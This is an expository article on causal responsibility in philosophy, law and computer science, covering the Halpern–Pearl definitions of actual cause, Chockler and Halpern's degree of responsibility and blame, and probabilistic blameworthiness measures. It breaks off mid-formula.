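# Pivotality and causal responsibility: measuring how far an agent's action caused an outcome

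## What it means for an action to be pivotal

Causal responsibility is the importance of an agent's action in bringing about an event, regardless of whether the agent deserves praise or blame. Courts need some version of this idea to decide who pays for a burnt house. Economists use it to explain whom people punish after a bad group decision, and computer scientists use it to trace a failure to the decisions that caused it. Most attempts to define it start by comparing what happened with what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

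An agent is pivotal for an event if a different action by that agent, with all else held fixed, would have prevented the event. Suppose Suzy throws a rock at a window while nobody else is around, and the window breaks. The window would not have broken if she hadn't thrown the rock, so Suzy was pivotal, and few people would hesitate to call her throw the cause. But if someone else there would have broken the window anyway, Suzy was not pivotal, even though it was her rock that broke it.

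### The desert traveller

*A Theory of Causal Responsibility Attribution* (Engl, 2022) opens with an old puzzle about a traveller crossing a desert. One enemy poisons the water in his bottle, a second empties the bottle, and the traveller dies of thirst. The paper uses this puzzle because neither enemy's action was pivotal. The traveller would still have died of thirst without the poison, and the poison would have killed him if the second enemy had left the bottle full.

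Lawyers call this comparison the but-for test. It counts something as a cause only if the event would not have happened without it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, this is by far the dominant explicit test of "cause in fact" in Anglo-American criminal and tort law. It is appealing because it identifies whether the defendant made a difference. But in the desert case, two people set out to kill a man who then died, and the test counts neither of their acts as a cause. This is a case of overdetermination, in which several actions were each enough for the event.

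Courts do not accept that result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, judges hold both actors liable when two culpable acts were each enough to cause a harm. When one sufficient act stopped another from taking effect, they hold only the actor whose act took effect liable for the harm. In practice, then, courts use a richer notion of cause than the official test.

In *Responsibility without Causation, Luck, and Dying of Thirst*, Talbert traces the puzzle to a 1925 article by James McLaughlin, in which the first enemy replaced the water with salt and the second stole the keg. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré later changed the salt to poison, and philosophers have disagreed about the answer ever since. J. L. Mackie held that the second enemy killed the traveller, because the missing water led to death by thirst, while the poison never took effect. Hart and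 Honoré objected that the second enemy had only taken away something lethal, and had probably lengthened the man's life. Carolina Sartorio, working with the salt version, concluded that neither enemy caused the death. Talbert suggests that the salt version is so hard partly because an absence of water is the same whoever produced it, whereas a house destroyed by flood looks different from one destroyed by fire.

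### Causal, moral and legal responsibility

People want to find a cause in the desert case partly because they are convinced that both enemies behaved wickedly, but wickedness is a separate matter from causation. Hart distinguished four kinds of responsibility: the duties that go with a role, causal responsibility, liability to legal sanctions, and the mental capacity to answer for one's conduct. Engl takes up only causal responsibility, as an objective base for judgments about the other kinds.

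In *Responsibility and Blame*, the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern also distinguish causal responsibility from wrongdoing. They deliberately leave the agent's intentions and alternatives out of their definitions. Their example is President Truman, who on their account was plainly responsible in part for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Judging whether he did wrong would require looking at what else he could have done and what would have followed.

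Blame can also be settled while the cause is still in doubt. Talbert imagines that the traveller's relatives, who are reasonably angry with both enemies, finally learn which one caused the death. He doubts that this would give them grounds for more anger. Conversely, in law, showing that the death would not have occurred without the act does not settle responsibility. In the English case *Regina v. Blaue*, the defendant stabbed a woman who then refused treatment on religious grounds, knowing that the refusal would kill her. She would not have died if he had not stabbed her. Courts nevertheless also ask whether the act was the "proximate" cause, and theorists disagree about whether that question concerns causation or policy.

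### Two models of a broken bottle

Most of the later work relies on the structural causal model, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl brought to the problem. It consists of variables and equations, and each equation determines the value of one variable from the values of others. Some variables represent background conditions and get their values from outside the model. A context is an assignment of values to these background variables. If no variable depends on itself, directly or through other variables, the context determines all the remaining values, and one can calculate them one after another.

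The equals sign in such a model works like an assignment in a computer program, so the variable on the left depends on those on the right, and not the reverse. Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a chosen value and solving the remaining equations again. This can change only the variables that depend on it, directly or indirectly. In *Pearl on Actual Causation*, Hitchcock (2021) gives a chain in which Suzy throws a rock, the rock flies, it hits the window and the window breaks. If one intervenes so that the rock does not hit, the window stays whole, but Suzy has still thrown the rock and it has still flown.

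In the standard test case, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock shatters it before Billy's gets there. Philosophers call this preemption, because one potential cause keeps another from taking effect. Suzy's throw fails the but-for test, since Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle if she had not thrown. Yet people seem to agree, as *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014) notes, that her throw was a cause and his was not.

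The simplest model of the story has three variables, each with the value 1 for yes and 0 for no: ST (Suzy throws), BT (Billy throws) and BS (the bottle shatters). The context makes both children throw, so ST = 1 and BT = 1. There is one further equation, in which ∨ means "or":

- BS = ST ∨ BT

Swap the two names and nothing changes. The same model would fit a story in which both rocks struck at the same instant, so no definition that works from these equations alone could favour Suzy. A better model adds SH (Suzy's rock hits the bottle) and BH (Billy's rock hits the intact bottle), with ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not":

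- SH = ST
- BH = BT ∧ ¬SH
- BS = SH ∨ BH

When both children throw, the equations give SH = 1, BH = 0 and BS = 1, so the bottle breaks and only Suzy's rock has hit it. If we intervene to set ST to 0, so that Suzy does not throw, SH becomes 0, BH becomes 1, and the bottle still shatters. So Suzy is still not pivotal, but the two children now differ in the model because Suzy's rock hit and Billy's did not.

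Halpern and Pearl conclude from this, in *Causes and Explanations*, that to argue that one thing rather than another was the cause, one needs a variable whose value would have differed had the other been the cause. In a murder trial, it might be the side on which the bullet entered. They also address the objection that the variables SH and BH build the answer into the model. They reply with a model that has time steps, in which the bottle is hit at a given moment if someone throws at that moment and the bottle is not already broken. No variable in this model records whose rock broke the bottle, but Suzy's throw is still a cause under their definition.

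### The Halpern–Pearl definition

One way to fix the but-for test is to apply it to a situation other than the actual one. (Legal theorists instead look for acts that were necessary elements of a sufficient set of conditions.) A contingency is a setting of other variables under which one tests whether an action makes a difference. If Billy had not thrown, Suzy's throw would have decided whether the bottle broke, so she is pivotal under that contingency. But Billy is also pivotal under the contingency that Suzy did not throw, so a good definition has to allow the first contingency and exclude the second.

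Halpern and Pearl do this with three conditions, of which the second has two parts. Write X = x for the candidate cause and φ for the outcome. Then X = x is an actual cause of φ, in a given model and context, if:

- AC1: X = x and φ both hold in the actual situation.
- AC2(a): there is a way to divide the model's non-background variables into two groups, Z (which includes X) and W, and there are values x′ for X and w′ for W, such that φ fails when X takes the value x′ and W takes the values w′.
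- AC2(b): φ still holds when X keeps its actual value x, whichever of the variables in W take their values from w′ and whichever of those in Z return to their actual values.
- AC3: X = x is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it satisfies AC1 and AC2.

AC1 is obvious, since nothing can cause what did not happen. AC3 excludes irrelevant parts from a cause. Without it, Suzy's throwing and sneezing would together count as a cause of the breakage. AC2 is the main condition. One can think of Z as the process that leads from cause to outcome, and of W as everything outside that process. AC2(a) is the but-for test under a contingency, and AC2(b) is a check that the contingency has not altered the process.

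The wording of AC2(b) dates from 2005. The 2001 version changed all the variables in W to their new values together, and a counterexample prompted the revision. In the counterexample, a prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and fires his own gun. A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C does. If B had shot and C had not, the prisoner's survival would have depended on whether A loaded the gun. The 2001 version therefore counted A as a cause of the death, even though B never fired the gun. The 2005 version also tests what happens if only C's action changes. In that case B still does not shoot, so the prisoner survives even though A loaded the gun, and A no longer counts as a cause.

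In the better model, Suzy's throw is a cause. Let W contain only BT, and set BT to 0. If Suzy does not throw either, then SH = 0, BH = 0 and the bottle survives, which satisfies AC2(a). If she does throw, her rock hits, and the bottle breaks whether or not Billy throws and whichever other variables we reset to their actual values, which satisfies AC2(b).

The corresponding test for Billy's throw puts ST in W and sets it to 0. If neither child throws, the bottle survives, so AC2(a) holds. To check AC2(b), suppose Billy throws, Suzy does not, and BH is returned to its actual value of 0. Neither rock hits and the bottle stays whole, so AC2(b) fails. No other division of the variables changes this result, because Billy's throw can affect the bottle only through BH. If BH is in W, its value no longer depends on his throw, and if it is in Z, AC2(b) allows it to be returned to 0, which removes the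 throw's effect on the bottle. The simple three-variable model has no BH, so both throws count as causes.

The same equations fit the desert case if emptying the bottle takes Suzy's role and poisoning it takes Billy's, with "he drinks poison" true only if the bottle was poisoned and not emptied. The second enemy's act is then a cause of death and the first enemy's is not. Mackie gives the same answer, as does *Probabilistic cause and the thirsty traveler*, which uses a quite different, probabilistic analysis. In a model with only three variables (poisoned, emptied, dead), both acts are causes. Much of the old dispute therefore depends on which model one accepts.

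Halpern and Pearl accept that a claim about causes holds only relative to a model. They think people who disagree should argue about which model represents the case better, as lawyers already do. Hitchcock is less comfortable with this, because the examples in the literature do not come with a preferred model. He concludes that no definition so far, by Pearl or anyone since, captures all of people's judgments about causes.

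### The modified definition of 2015

The restrictions in AC2(b) are awkward to check, and researchers kept finding counterexamples to the definition. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, proposed a simpler rule, under which a contingency may hold variables fixed only at their actual values. AC1 and AC3 stay the same. AC2 now requires only that, for some set of variables W and some other value x′ of X, φ fails when X is set to x′ and the variables in W keep their actual values. AC2(b) becomes unnecessary, because φ still holds when X and the variables in W all keep their actual values.

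Suzy's throw passes the test if we hold BH at its actual value of 0, meaning that Billy's rock did not hit, because the bottle would then not break without her throw. Billy's throw fails because Suzy threw and her rock hit, so the bottle would still break without his throw, whichever other variables we hold at their actual values. The 2026 paper *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* still uses this story as its canonical case of preemption and reaches the same verdicts by the same method.

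The route is odd because it requires imagining that Suzy doesn't throw, Billy throws with perfect aim, and his rock still fails to hit an intact bottle. Chockler and Halpern had earlier identified this combination as one that a modeller might want to rule out as unreasonable. The modified definition depends on it, because no other choice of frozen variables makes Suzy's throw a cause. Halpern's defence is that when people argue that Suzy, not Billy, was the cause, they point to what actually happened, which is that Billy's rock missed.

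The change matters most where two causes are on an equal footing. Suppose lightning and an arsonist's match each suffice to burn down a forest. Each is a cause under the earlier definitions, but neither is under the modified one, because either would be pivotal only if the other were absent, and the other was actually there. The lightning and the match together are the cause, and each is only part of it. The same probabilistic analysis of the desert finds that in the emptied-canteen version neither enemy's act is a cause, but the two acts together are. Halpern proves that anything that is part of a cause under the modified definition was already a cause under both earlier ones.

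The modified definition rules out some causes that the earlier definitions allow. Suppose an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison a man's coffee, a bodyguard puts in an antidote anyway, and the man lives. The earlier definitions count the antidote as a cause of his survival because, if the assassin had gone ahead, the man would have died without it. The modified definition counts the antidote only as part of a joint cause, together with the assassin's restraint.

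A case about pollution shows what is left over. One company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, another dumps 60, and the fish die. If it took 120 kilograms to kill them, both companies were pivotal. If 50 would have been enough, the modified definition makes the two companies a cause only jointly. If it took 80, then the larger polluter alone is the cause. Under the earlier definitions the smaller one can be a cause as well, but only if the larger could have dumped some middling amount, such as 50 kilograms, which seems a strange thing for the answer to hang on. The law, Halpern notes, would typically want to call the smaller company a contributing cause. He suggests that questions of this kind belong to measures that come in degrees. (Sequences of decisions bring difficulties of their own, for which Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility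 Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, change the definition again.)

### How close an action came

Every definition so far is binary. But the search for a contingency also shows how much would have to change for an action to become pivotal, and measures of causal responsibility use this to express how close the action came. In the desert example, either enemy would have been pivotal if the other had stayed at home, so Engl assigns each of them partial causal responsibility. This includes the poisoner, even though the traveller never drank the poison, because Engl counts changes in what other people do and does not consider which chain of events led to the death. A voter in a landslide is much further from being pivotal, since many others would have to switch sides before one ballot could decide the result. Chockler and Halpern measure this closeness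 as 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of changes that would make the action pivotal.

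## Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility

The original Halpern–Pearl definition treats a landslide and a close race alike. If Mr B beats Mr G 11–0, each of the eleven votes is a cause of his victory, because each would have been pivotal if enough other voters had voted for Mr G. If he wins 6–5, each of the six votes for him is also a cause. Chockler and Halpern thought a voter in the close race bears more responsibility for the result, and they proposed the degree of responsibility to express the difference.

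### Counting the changes

The calculation has three steps:

1. Check whether the action is an actual cause of the event. If it is not, its degree of responsibility is 0.
2. If it is, go through the contingencies that satisfy AC2, and in each one count the variables in W whose values differ from their actual values. The smallest count is k.
3. The degree of responsibility is 1/(k+1).

An action that is already pivotal has a degree of 1, because no changes are needed to make it so. If one change is needed, the degree is 1/2; if two are needed, it is 1/3, and so on. A contingency may also hold some variables fixed at their actual values, but these do not count toward k, the number of changes.

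In the election, each voter is a variable with the value 1 for Mr B and 0 for Mr G, and Mr B wins if he gets at least six votes. After the 11–0 result, if four voters switched sides, Mr B would lead 7–4 and would still win 6–5 if one more switched. If five switched, he would lead 6–5, and any one of his remaining voters could make him lose. So k is 5 and each voter's degree is 1/6. After a 6–5 result, any of Mr B's six voters could have changed the outcome alone, so k is 0 and the degree is 1. With 1001 voters, Mr B needs 501 votes. After a unanimous result, 500 others must switch before one vote matters, so each voter's degree is 1/501.

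More generally, if an odd number N of people vote and the winner gets w votes, then k = w − (N+1)/2. People who voted for Mr G have degree 0, because their votes were not causes of his opponent's victory.

| Result | k | Degree of each winning voter | Sum over the winning voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–5 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 8–3 | 2 | 1/3 | 8/3 |
| 11–0 | 5 | 1/6 | 11/6 |
| 1001–0 | 500 | 1/501 | 1001/501 |

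### How the model changes the number

Suzy's throw can have different degrees of responsibility in different models of the same story. In the simple model, where the bottle shatters if either child throws, her throw becomes pivotal if Billy does not throw. That is one change, so her degree is 1/2, and so is Billy's. The finer model also records whose rock hit. If Billy still throws but BH is held at its actual value of 0, the bottle shatters only if Suzy throws. This changes no variable in W, so her degree is 1. Billy's throw is not a cause in this model, so his degree is 0.

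A degree of 1 does not guarantee that the agent was pivotal, since Suzy's throw has a degree of 1 and the bottle would have broken without it. Chockler and Halpern write that a cause has a degree strictly between 0 and 1 unless changing it alone would prevent the event, but their own treatment of Suzy is an exception.

The degree of 1 also depends on the odd contingency in which Billy's perfect throw misses an intact bottle. For such cases, Halpern and Pearl had already suggested that the modeller specify which combinations of values are reasonable, called allowable settings, and let contingencies use only those. If the modeller rules out Billy's miss, the remaining contingency with the fewest changes is that Billy does not throw, and Suzy's degree is 1/2 again. Chockler and Halpern seem to prefer this answer, because in their introduction they give her degree as 1/2 without qualification.

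In the simple model of the desert case, both enemies have a degree of responsibility of 1/2. In the finer model, the poisoner has a degree of 0 and the enemy who emptied the bottle has a degree of 1, or 1/2 if we rule out the possibility that a man drinks from a full, poisoned bottle without taking in any poison.

Someone still has to decide which settings are allowable. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) replaced the list of allowable settings with a ranking of possible worlds by how normal they are. A contingency then counts only if the world it describes is at least as normal as the actual one. Normality depends partly on how often things happen and partly on moral rules and conventions, some of which come from the law. If a seat belt falls short of the legal standard and breaks in a fatal crash, a court can treat it as a cause of the death, but if it met the standard and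 broke under extreme force, the court would blame the circumstances of the crash.

Halpern recognises the danger that a modeller could make any causal claim false by ranking the actual world as more normal than every alternative. He answers that psychologists have partly listed what people treat as normal, so others can criticise the modeller's choice. That answer is reasonable for Suzy and Billy, since nearly everyone would agree that a perfect throw does not miss, but it helps less when people disagree about the norms themselves.

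An agent's degree of responsibility can depend on the choice of variables, even when nobody disputes what happened. Chockler and Halpern show this by representing ten of the voters in the 11–0 vote with a single variable, whose value lists all ten votes. Changing five of those votes now counts as changing one variable, so the remaining voter's degree rises from 1/6 to 1/2. Chockler and Halpern say that suitable weights on the variables would fix this case, and they warn modellers to be aware of the effect.

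### The preprint, the journal version and the restated measure

Chockler and Halpern circulated the paper as a preprint in 2003 and published the journal version in October 2004. Both versions have the same definition and voting examples, except that the journal version adds the example of the ten voters in one variable. It also corrects a slip in the discussion of Suzy's legal liability. The preprint gives her degree of responsibility as "0 or 1/2", depending on the allowable settings, while the journal version gives 1 or 1/2, which agrees with the worked example in both versions.

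The proofs changed more, but the theorems about the degree of responsibility stayed the same. The preprint's main complexity proof starts from a problem about logical formulas restricted to 3-CNF, a form in which short "or" statements are joined by "and". The problem is easier for these formulas than the proof requires, and the journal version drops the restriction. Chockler and Halpern thank their reviewers for pointing out that some proofs needed correcting.

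Halpern's modified definition of 2015 required a new measure, because it only freezes variables at their actual values and so leaves no changes in W to count. *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* (Alechina, Halpern and Logan, 2017) sets out the version that Halpern devised for this definition. An action that is not part of any cause has degree 0. Otherwise, for each cause that includes the action, one adds the number of variables in the cause to the number that must be frozen to show that it is a cause. The degree is 1/k, where k is the smallest of these totals. The formula no longer adds 1 because k already includes the action itself.

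The two versions agree on the votes and the forest fire. Any six of the eleven voters form a joint cause of the 11–0 victory, and no variable needs to be frozen, so each voter gets 1/6. Lightning and a dropped match that would each have burned down the forest get 1/2 each. The results differ for Suzy in the finer model. Her throw is a cause by itself, but only if we freeze BH, so two variables count and her degree is 1/2. The restated measure therefore gives 1/2 in both models without any list of allowable settings, because a frozen variable now counts as much as a changed one did.

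The change also removes an oddity that the philosopher Jonathan Livengood found in the earlier definitions. Suppose candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2. B's two supporters are not causes of A's victory. But if there is also a third candidate, C, for whom nobody votes, Halpern explains that B's supporters become causes under the earlier definitions. If eight of A's supporters had switched to C, A would have beaten C by 9 votes to 8, and one of B's supporters could have forced a tie by voting for C. By the 1/(k+1) rule, each of B's supporters has a degree of 1/9, close to the 1/8 for each of A's supporters. Under the modified definition, B's supporters are not causes, and their degree is 0.

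The restated measure is less helpful in the version of the polluted river example where 80 kilograms would have killed the fish. The larger polluter has degree 1 under every definition. Under the earlier definitions, the smaller polluter has degree 1/2 if the larger one could have dumped some intermediate amount, and 0 otherwise. Under the modified definition, its degree is 0 in either case. The measure grades only causes, so an action that the underlying definition doesn't count as a cause always gets 0. For this case, Halpern suggests relying mainly on the degree of blame, which takes account of what the company could have known about the other's dumping.

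Alechina and colleagues wanted a measure for plans that several agents carry out together. In one of their examples, the goal is to lay cables for traffic signals and then surface the road over them. One contractor is to lay the cables. Another is to do preparatory work beforehand and surface the road afterwards, but does neither, so the cable-layer never gets a chance to start. If the cable-layer was willing to work, its degree of responsibility for the failure is 0. If it would not have turned up anyway, the cause has three parts, because all three tasks lacked a willing contractor, and the cable-layer's degree is 1/3.

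For an agent with several tasks, Alechina and colleagues use m/k, where m is the number of variables in the cause that the agent controls. If more than one choice of cause and frozen variables is possible, they take the largest m/k. The other contractor, which failed at two tasks, therefore gets 2/3 if the cable-layer was also unwilling and 1 if the cable-layer was willing.

### Checking programs and designing for failure

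Chockler and Halpern also applied the measure to software and hardware in a companion paper with Orna Kupferman, *What Causes a System to Satisfy a Specification?* The paper deals with model checking, in which a computer tests whether a formal model of a system satisfies a precise requirement, such as that a certain condition must eventually hold. If the condition holds in only one state of the system, that state has a degree of responsibility of 1 for satisfying the requirement. If it holds in three states, each has degree 1/3, because the condition would have to fail in the other two before it became pivotal.

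Chockler and Halpern suggest re-examining a system in which many states have a low degree of responsibility. The requirement may be incomplete (for example, it may omit that the condition must hold three times), or the program may have produced redundant states. Redundancy is useful, however, when parts can fail. If three states each have a degree of 1/3, the system will still satisfy the requirement when any two of them fail at the same time. To make a system tolerate faults, an engineer should ensure that no component has a high degree of responsibility for the outcome.

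The measure suits this task better than it suits voting. An engineer wants to know the smallest number of simultaneous failures that would break the system, which is k+1 in this example. The engineer doesn't need the degrees of the three states to add up to a particular total, or to know whether one state deserves more credit than another.

### How hard the degree is to compute

A large model may have a vast number of contingencies to try. Computer scientists describe this kind of difficulty with complexity classes. P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. NP contains those for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. The next class up, Σ₂, contains those for which a computer can do so with the help of an oracle, an imaginary device that solves any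 NP problem in one step. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and a computer can quickly translate every other problem in the class into it.

Eiter and Lukasiewicz showed that, under the 2001 definition, deciding whether an action is a cause is Σ₂-complete in general and NP-complete in binary models, where every variable has two possible values. Binary search can find a cause's degree of responsibility. A model with n variables has at most about n possible degrees. One asks an oracle whether the degree is at least as high as some middle value, discards half of the candidates, and repeats, which takes about log n questions.

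Chockler and Halpern proved that computing the degree of responsibility is complete for the class of functions computable in polynomial time with about log n queries to a Σ₂ oracle, so one cannot expect a much better method in general. For binary models, an NP oracle is enough. *What Causes a System to Satisfy a Specification?* proves the matching completeness result, which also covers Boolean circuits. It also identifies special cases that are much easier and practical to compute.

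Completeness compares a problem's difficulty with that of other problems, and it does not prove that calculating the degree of responsibility takes exponential time. Nobody has proved that P and NP differ. If they were equal, the higher classes of the polynomial hierarchy would also equal P, and a computer could find any degree of responsibility in polynomial time.

The complexity results changed each time the definition of cause changed. *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues, 2014) works them out for the 2005 definition, which, unlike the 2001 definition, allows causes that consist of several variables. For single-variable causes, computing the degree of responsibility in general models is as hard as before, but binary models are no longer easier. For causes of any size, the problem is complete for the class of problems that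 can be solved with log n questions to a D₂ oracle. The answer to a D₂ problem is yes exactly when the answer to one Σ₂ question is yes and the answer to another is no.

| Definition of cause | Kind of model | Oracle for the log n questions |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | binary | NP |
| 2001 | general | Σ₂ |
| 2005, single-variable causes | binary or general | Σ₂ |
| 2005, causes of any size | binary or general | D₂ |
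| 2015 | general | Σ₂ |

Halpern claimed lower complexity as one advantage of the 2015 definition. Checking whether a single variable's value is a cause is only NP-complete, even in general models. But this advantage does not extend to degrees. An action's degree can now come from its being part of a joint cause, so finding the degree requires searching for joint causes that contain the action and checking that none of them has a superfluous part. Alechina and colleagues proved that deciding whether an action is part of a cause is Σ₂-complete, and so is deciding whether its degree is at least 1/k.

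Degrees of responsibility are easier to compute for team plans. A team plan gives a binary model whose equations contain no negation, and deciding whether a degree is at least 1/k in such a model is NP-complete. If there is only one way to meet the preconditions of each task, the equations contain only "and", and computing the degree takes polynomial time.

### What a single count leaves out

Chockler and Halpern say that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for their measure, which Halpern later called "admittedly a naive definition". He thinks other versions may suit some applications better.

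One limit is that the degrees are not shares. The six winners of a 6–5 vote have degrees that add up to 6, and the eleven winners of the landslide have degrees that add up to 11/6. Halpern points out that the degree lies between 0 and 1 but does not behave like a probability. This makes it awkward to use for dividing compensation. Suppose Ned's bottle is worth $100. If both rocks hit it at once and either would have broken it, Suzy and Billy each have degree 1/2, and one might think that each owes Ned $50. If it took both rocks to break it, each has degree 1, but nobody would conclude that each owes $100.

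Chockler and Halpern accept that American tort law does not follow their degrees of responsibility in either case. Under a standard legal principle, a defendant's responsibility does not shrink because someone else also caused the harm. If Billy has no money, Ned can recover the full $100 from Suzy. They add that a court would probably hold Billy partly responsible even if Suzy's rock hit first, which makes his degree 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the opposite practice for cases in which one act stops another from taking effect. Chockler and Halpern argue that a formal analysis could still clarify what legal judgments rest on, but this leaves open how a court should get from degrees to damages.

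The measure also does not account for how many people were pivotal together. A voter who alone decides a 1–0 election has degree 1, and so does each of the hundred voters on the winning side of a 100–99 election. One of the hundred might well object that he was not the only one who voted for the winner. Chockler and Halpern concede the point and mention that Halpern was working with Itzhak Gilboa on a definition based on the Shapley value, which divides a total among the members of a group.

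Chockler and Halpern's example about unequal contributions contains a mistake. One person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch and another dumps 100. The porch can bear only 999 pounds, so it collapses. They say that each person has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, that the one who dumped 900 pounds should intuitively bear more responsibility, and that weights can produce this result. They define the weighted degree as the weight of the action divided by the combined weight of the action and the variables in W, for the lightest W that satisfies AC2.

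But the porch would have held either load without the other. Both people were therefore pivotal, so W can be empty and each has a degree of 1. The weighted formula also gives 1 for both, as 900/900 and 100/100. The example works only for a weaker porch that either load alone would have broken. There the unweighted degrees are 1/2, and the weights change them to 9/10 and 1/10. So weights can separate unequal contributions when each was enough to cause the harm, but not when the harm required both.

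Another difficulty is that only the smallest contingency counts, however few others there are. Halpern imagines that one voter controls 8 votes and another controls 3, and that both give all their votes to Mr B. If voters can't split their votes, the one with 8 is pivotal and the one with 3 is not a cause. If they can, the voter with 3 becomes pivotal when the other divides the 8 votes equally, and so has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. The degree would still be 1/2 if that voter had a single vote and the other had 1,000.

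Halpern considers two repairs. The first again uses weights, so that changing a large block of votes counts as a bigger change than changing a small one. The modeller must choose the weights, and Halpern doubts that this repair would capture all our intuitions. For example, if a third voter casts 10 votes for Mr G, then Mr B needs both the 8-vote and the 3-vote blocks to win, and many people would hold the voters who cast them equally responsible.

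The second repair is to count how many of the possible changes would make an action pivotal. The larger voter could have given Mr B any number of votes from 0 to 7 instead of 8. The smaller voter would be pivotal in three of these eight cases (3, 4 or 5 votes), so the degree would be 3/8. With 1 vote against 1,000, only an even split would make the small voter pivotal, and the degree would fall to 1/1,000. This fits the difference in power much better and needs no extra information from the modeller. Halpern had not explored its consequences, but he cites experiments suggesting that people do take into account the number of ways to become pivotal.

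Counting possibilities still treats them all as equally likely, and the original measure has the same weakness. In the 11–0 election, k is 5 whether the other voters were undecided until the last minute or had supported Mr B all their lives. Halpern mentions that the degree could be made to fall faster, for example as 1/2ᵏ, which would give each voter in the landslide 1/32 instead of 1/6. This lowers the degree more for distant contingencies, but five easy changes still lower it as much as five nearly impossible ones. His ranking by normality can exclude a far-fetched contingency, but every change in the remaining contingencies still counts equally. The degree of blame uses probabilities to average the degree of responsibility over the situations that an agent thought possible, but within each situation the changes again count equally.

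## Adding probability: responsibility before and after the outcome

Calculating the degree of responsibility requires knowing the facts, which in the 11–0 election are how everybody voted and that the majority wins. People rarely know that much before they act. They may not know what others will do or what their own action will cause, and chance may intervene between the action and its result. Four measures account for this uncertainty. They often give different results in simple cases, mostly because they compare the agent's action with different things.

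### Averaging over what the agent thought possible

Chockler and Halpern distinguish two kinds of ignorance. A doctor may not know whether a patient has high blood pressure, which is ignorance of the context, or may not know a drug's side effects, which is ignorance of the equations. They call a model together with a context a situation, and they represent the agent's beliefs just before acting as a set of situations with a probability for each. The degree of blame is the degree of responsibility that the agent should expect the action to have:

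- degree of blame = Σ Pr(situation) × degree of responsibility of the action in that situation

The sum covers every situation that the agent thought possible. Suppose Suzy is about to throw her rock and considers four situations equally likely. In the first, Billy has already thrown and the bottle is broken. In the second, the bottle is whole and Billy throws extra hard, so both rocks hit it at the same moment. In the third, he throws normally and her rock gets there first. In the fourth, he doesn't throw.

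| Situation | Suzy's degree of responsibility | With allowable settings only |
|---|---|---|
| Bottle already broken | 0 | 0 |
| Both rocks hit at once | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Suzy's rock hits first | 1 | 1/2 |
| Billy does not throw | 1 | 1 |
| Average (degree of blame) | 5/8 | 1/2 |

The two columns differ only in the third situation, because the allowable settings exclude a miss by Billy.

An agent's degree of responsibility can differ from their degree of blame. Suppose ten excellent marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one rifle holds a live bullet, and none of them knows which. The man who fired the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the other nine have 0. If each man thinks every rifle is equally likely to be the loaded one, all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. If they are instead certain but wrong, a marksman who kills the prisoner believing he has a blank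 has a degree of blame of 0, while one who fires a blank believing it is the live bullet has a degree of blame of 1.

The smaller polluter can also have some degree of blame in the version where 80 kilograms is enough to kill the fish. Suppose this company thought it equally likely that the other would dump 50 kilograms or 100. Its own 60 kilograms would be pivotal in the first case, but would not be a cause in the second under the modified definition. Its degree of blame is therefore 1/2, even though its degree of responsibility turned out to be 0.

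### Whose beliefs count

A doctor gives a patient a drug, and the patient dies because the drug is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. If the doctor had no idea that the drug could kill anyone, the degree of blame relative to the doctor's own beliefs is 0. But a lawyer might argue that the side effect was well documented, and that the doctor should have known about it and measured the patient's blood pressure. The degree of blame is high relative to the beliefs the doctor would then have had. Chockler and Halpern also consider the doctor's beliefs after the death, when the drug seems a much more likely cause than it did before. They cite Hart and Honoré in saying that different legal theories have treated each of these three sets of beliefs as relevant.

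The formula works with any of these beliefs, so it cannot settle which to use. Chockler and Halpern leave it to the lawyer to convince the court. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, face the same choice and lean towards the beliefs that the agent should have had. In one of their examples, a driver runs over a pedestrian after drinking several bottles of beer. They see no reason to reduce the blame even if the driver sincerely thought an accident was unlikely. They take the same view of a doctor who was too lazy to read the warnings.

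### Comparing the chances under different actions

The degree of blame still relies on contingencies and on a count of changes. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner drop both and compare the probability of the outcome under the chosen action with its probability under each alternative. Write a for the action, a′ for an alternative and φ for the outcome. The first step is to calculate how much likelier the action made the outcome:

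- δ = max(0, Pr(φ if the agent does a) − Pr(φ if the agent does a′))

Suppose six people will die if an agent does nothing. Pulling a lever would reduce one person's chance of dying to 0.2 but would not help the other five. An agent who does nothing has a degree of blameworthiness of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for the first person's death, if pulling the lever has no drawbacks, and 0 for the other five deaths. Blame for a particular outcome therefore requires an alternative that would have made that outcome less likely, not just one that was better overall. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner compare this to the way a prosecutor decides which charges to bring.

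This measure can give a high number to someone who did the right thing. In the trolley problem, an agent can divert a runaway trolley from a track with five people on it to a track with one. Diverting it raises the one person's chance of dying from 0 to 1, so the agent counts as fully blameworthy for that death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this result because they treat blameworthiness as only one component of moral responsibility, alongside causation and intention, though they leave open how to combine the three. The agent did not intend the death, which was a side effect of saving five people.

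They do, however, make an allowance for cost. Suppose Bob can save Tom only by giving up his own life, and Bob does nothing. Here δ is 1, the highest possible value, but people do not normally blame Bob. If c(a) is the cost of the action and c(a′) the cost of the alternative, the degree of blameworthiness relative to that alternative is:

- δ × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N

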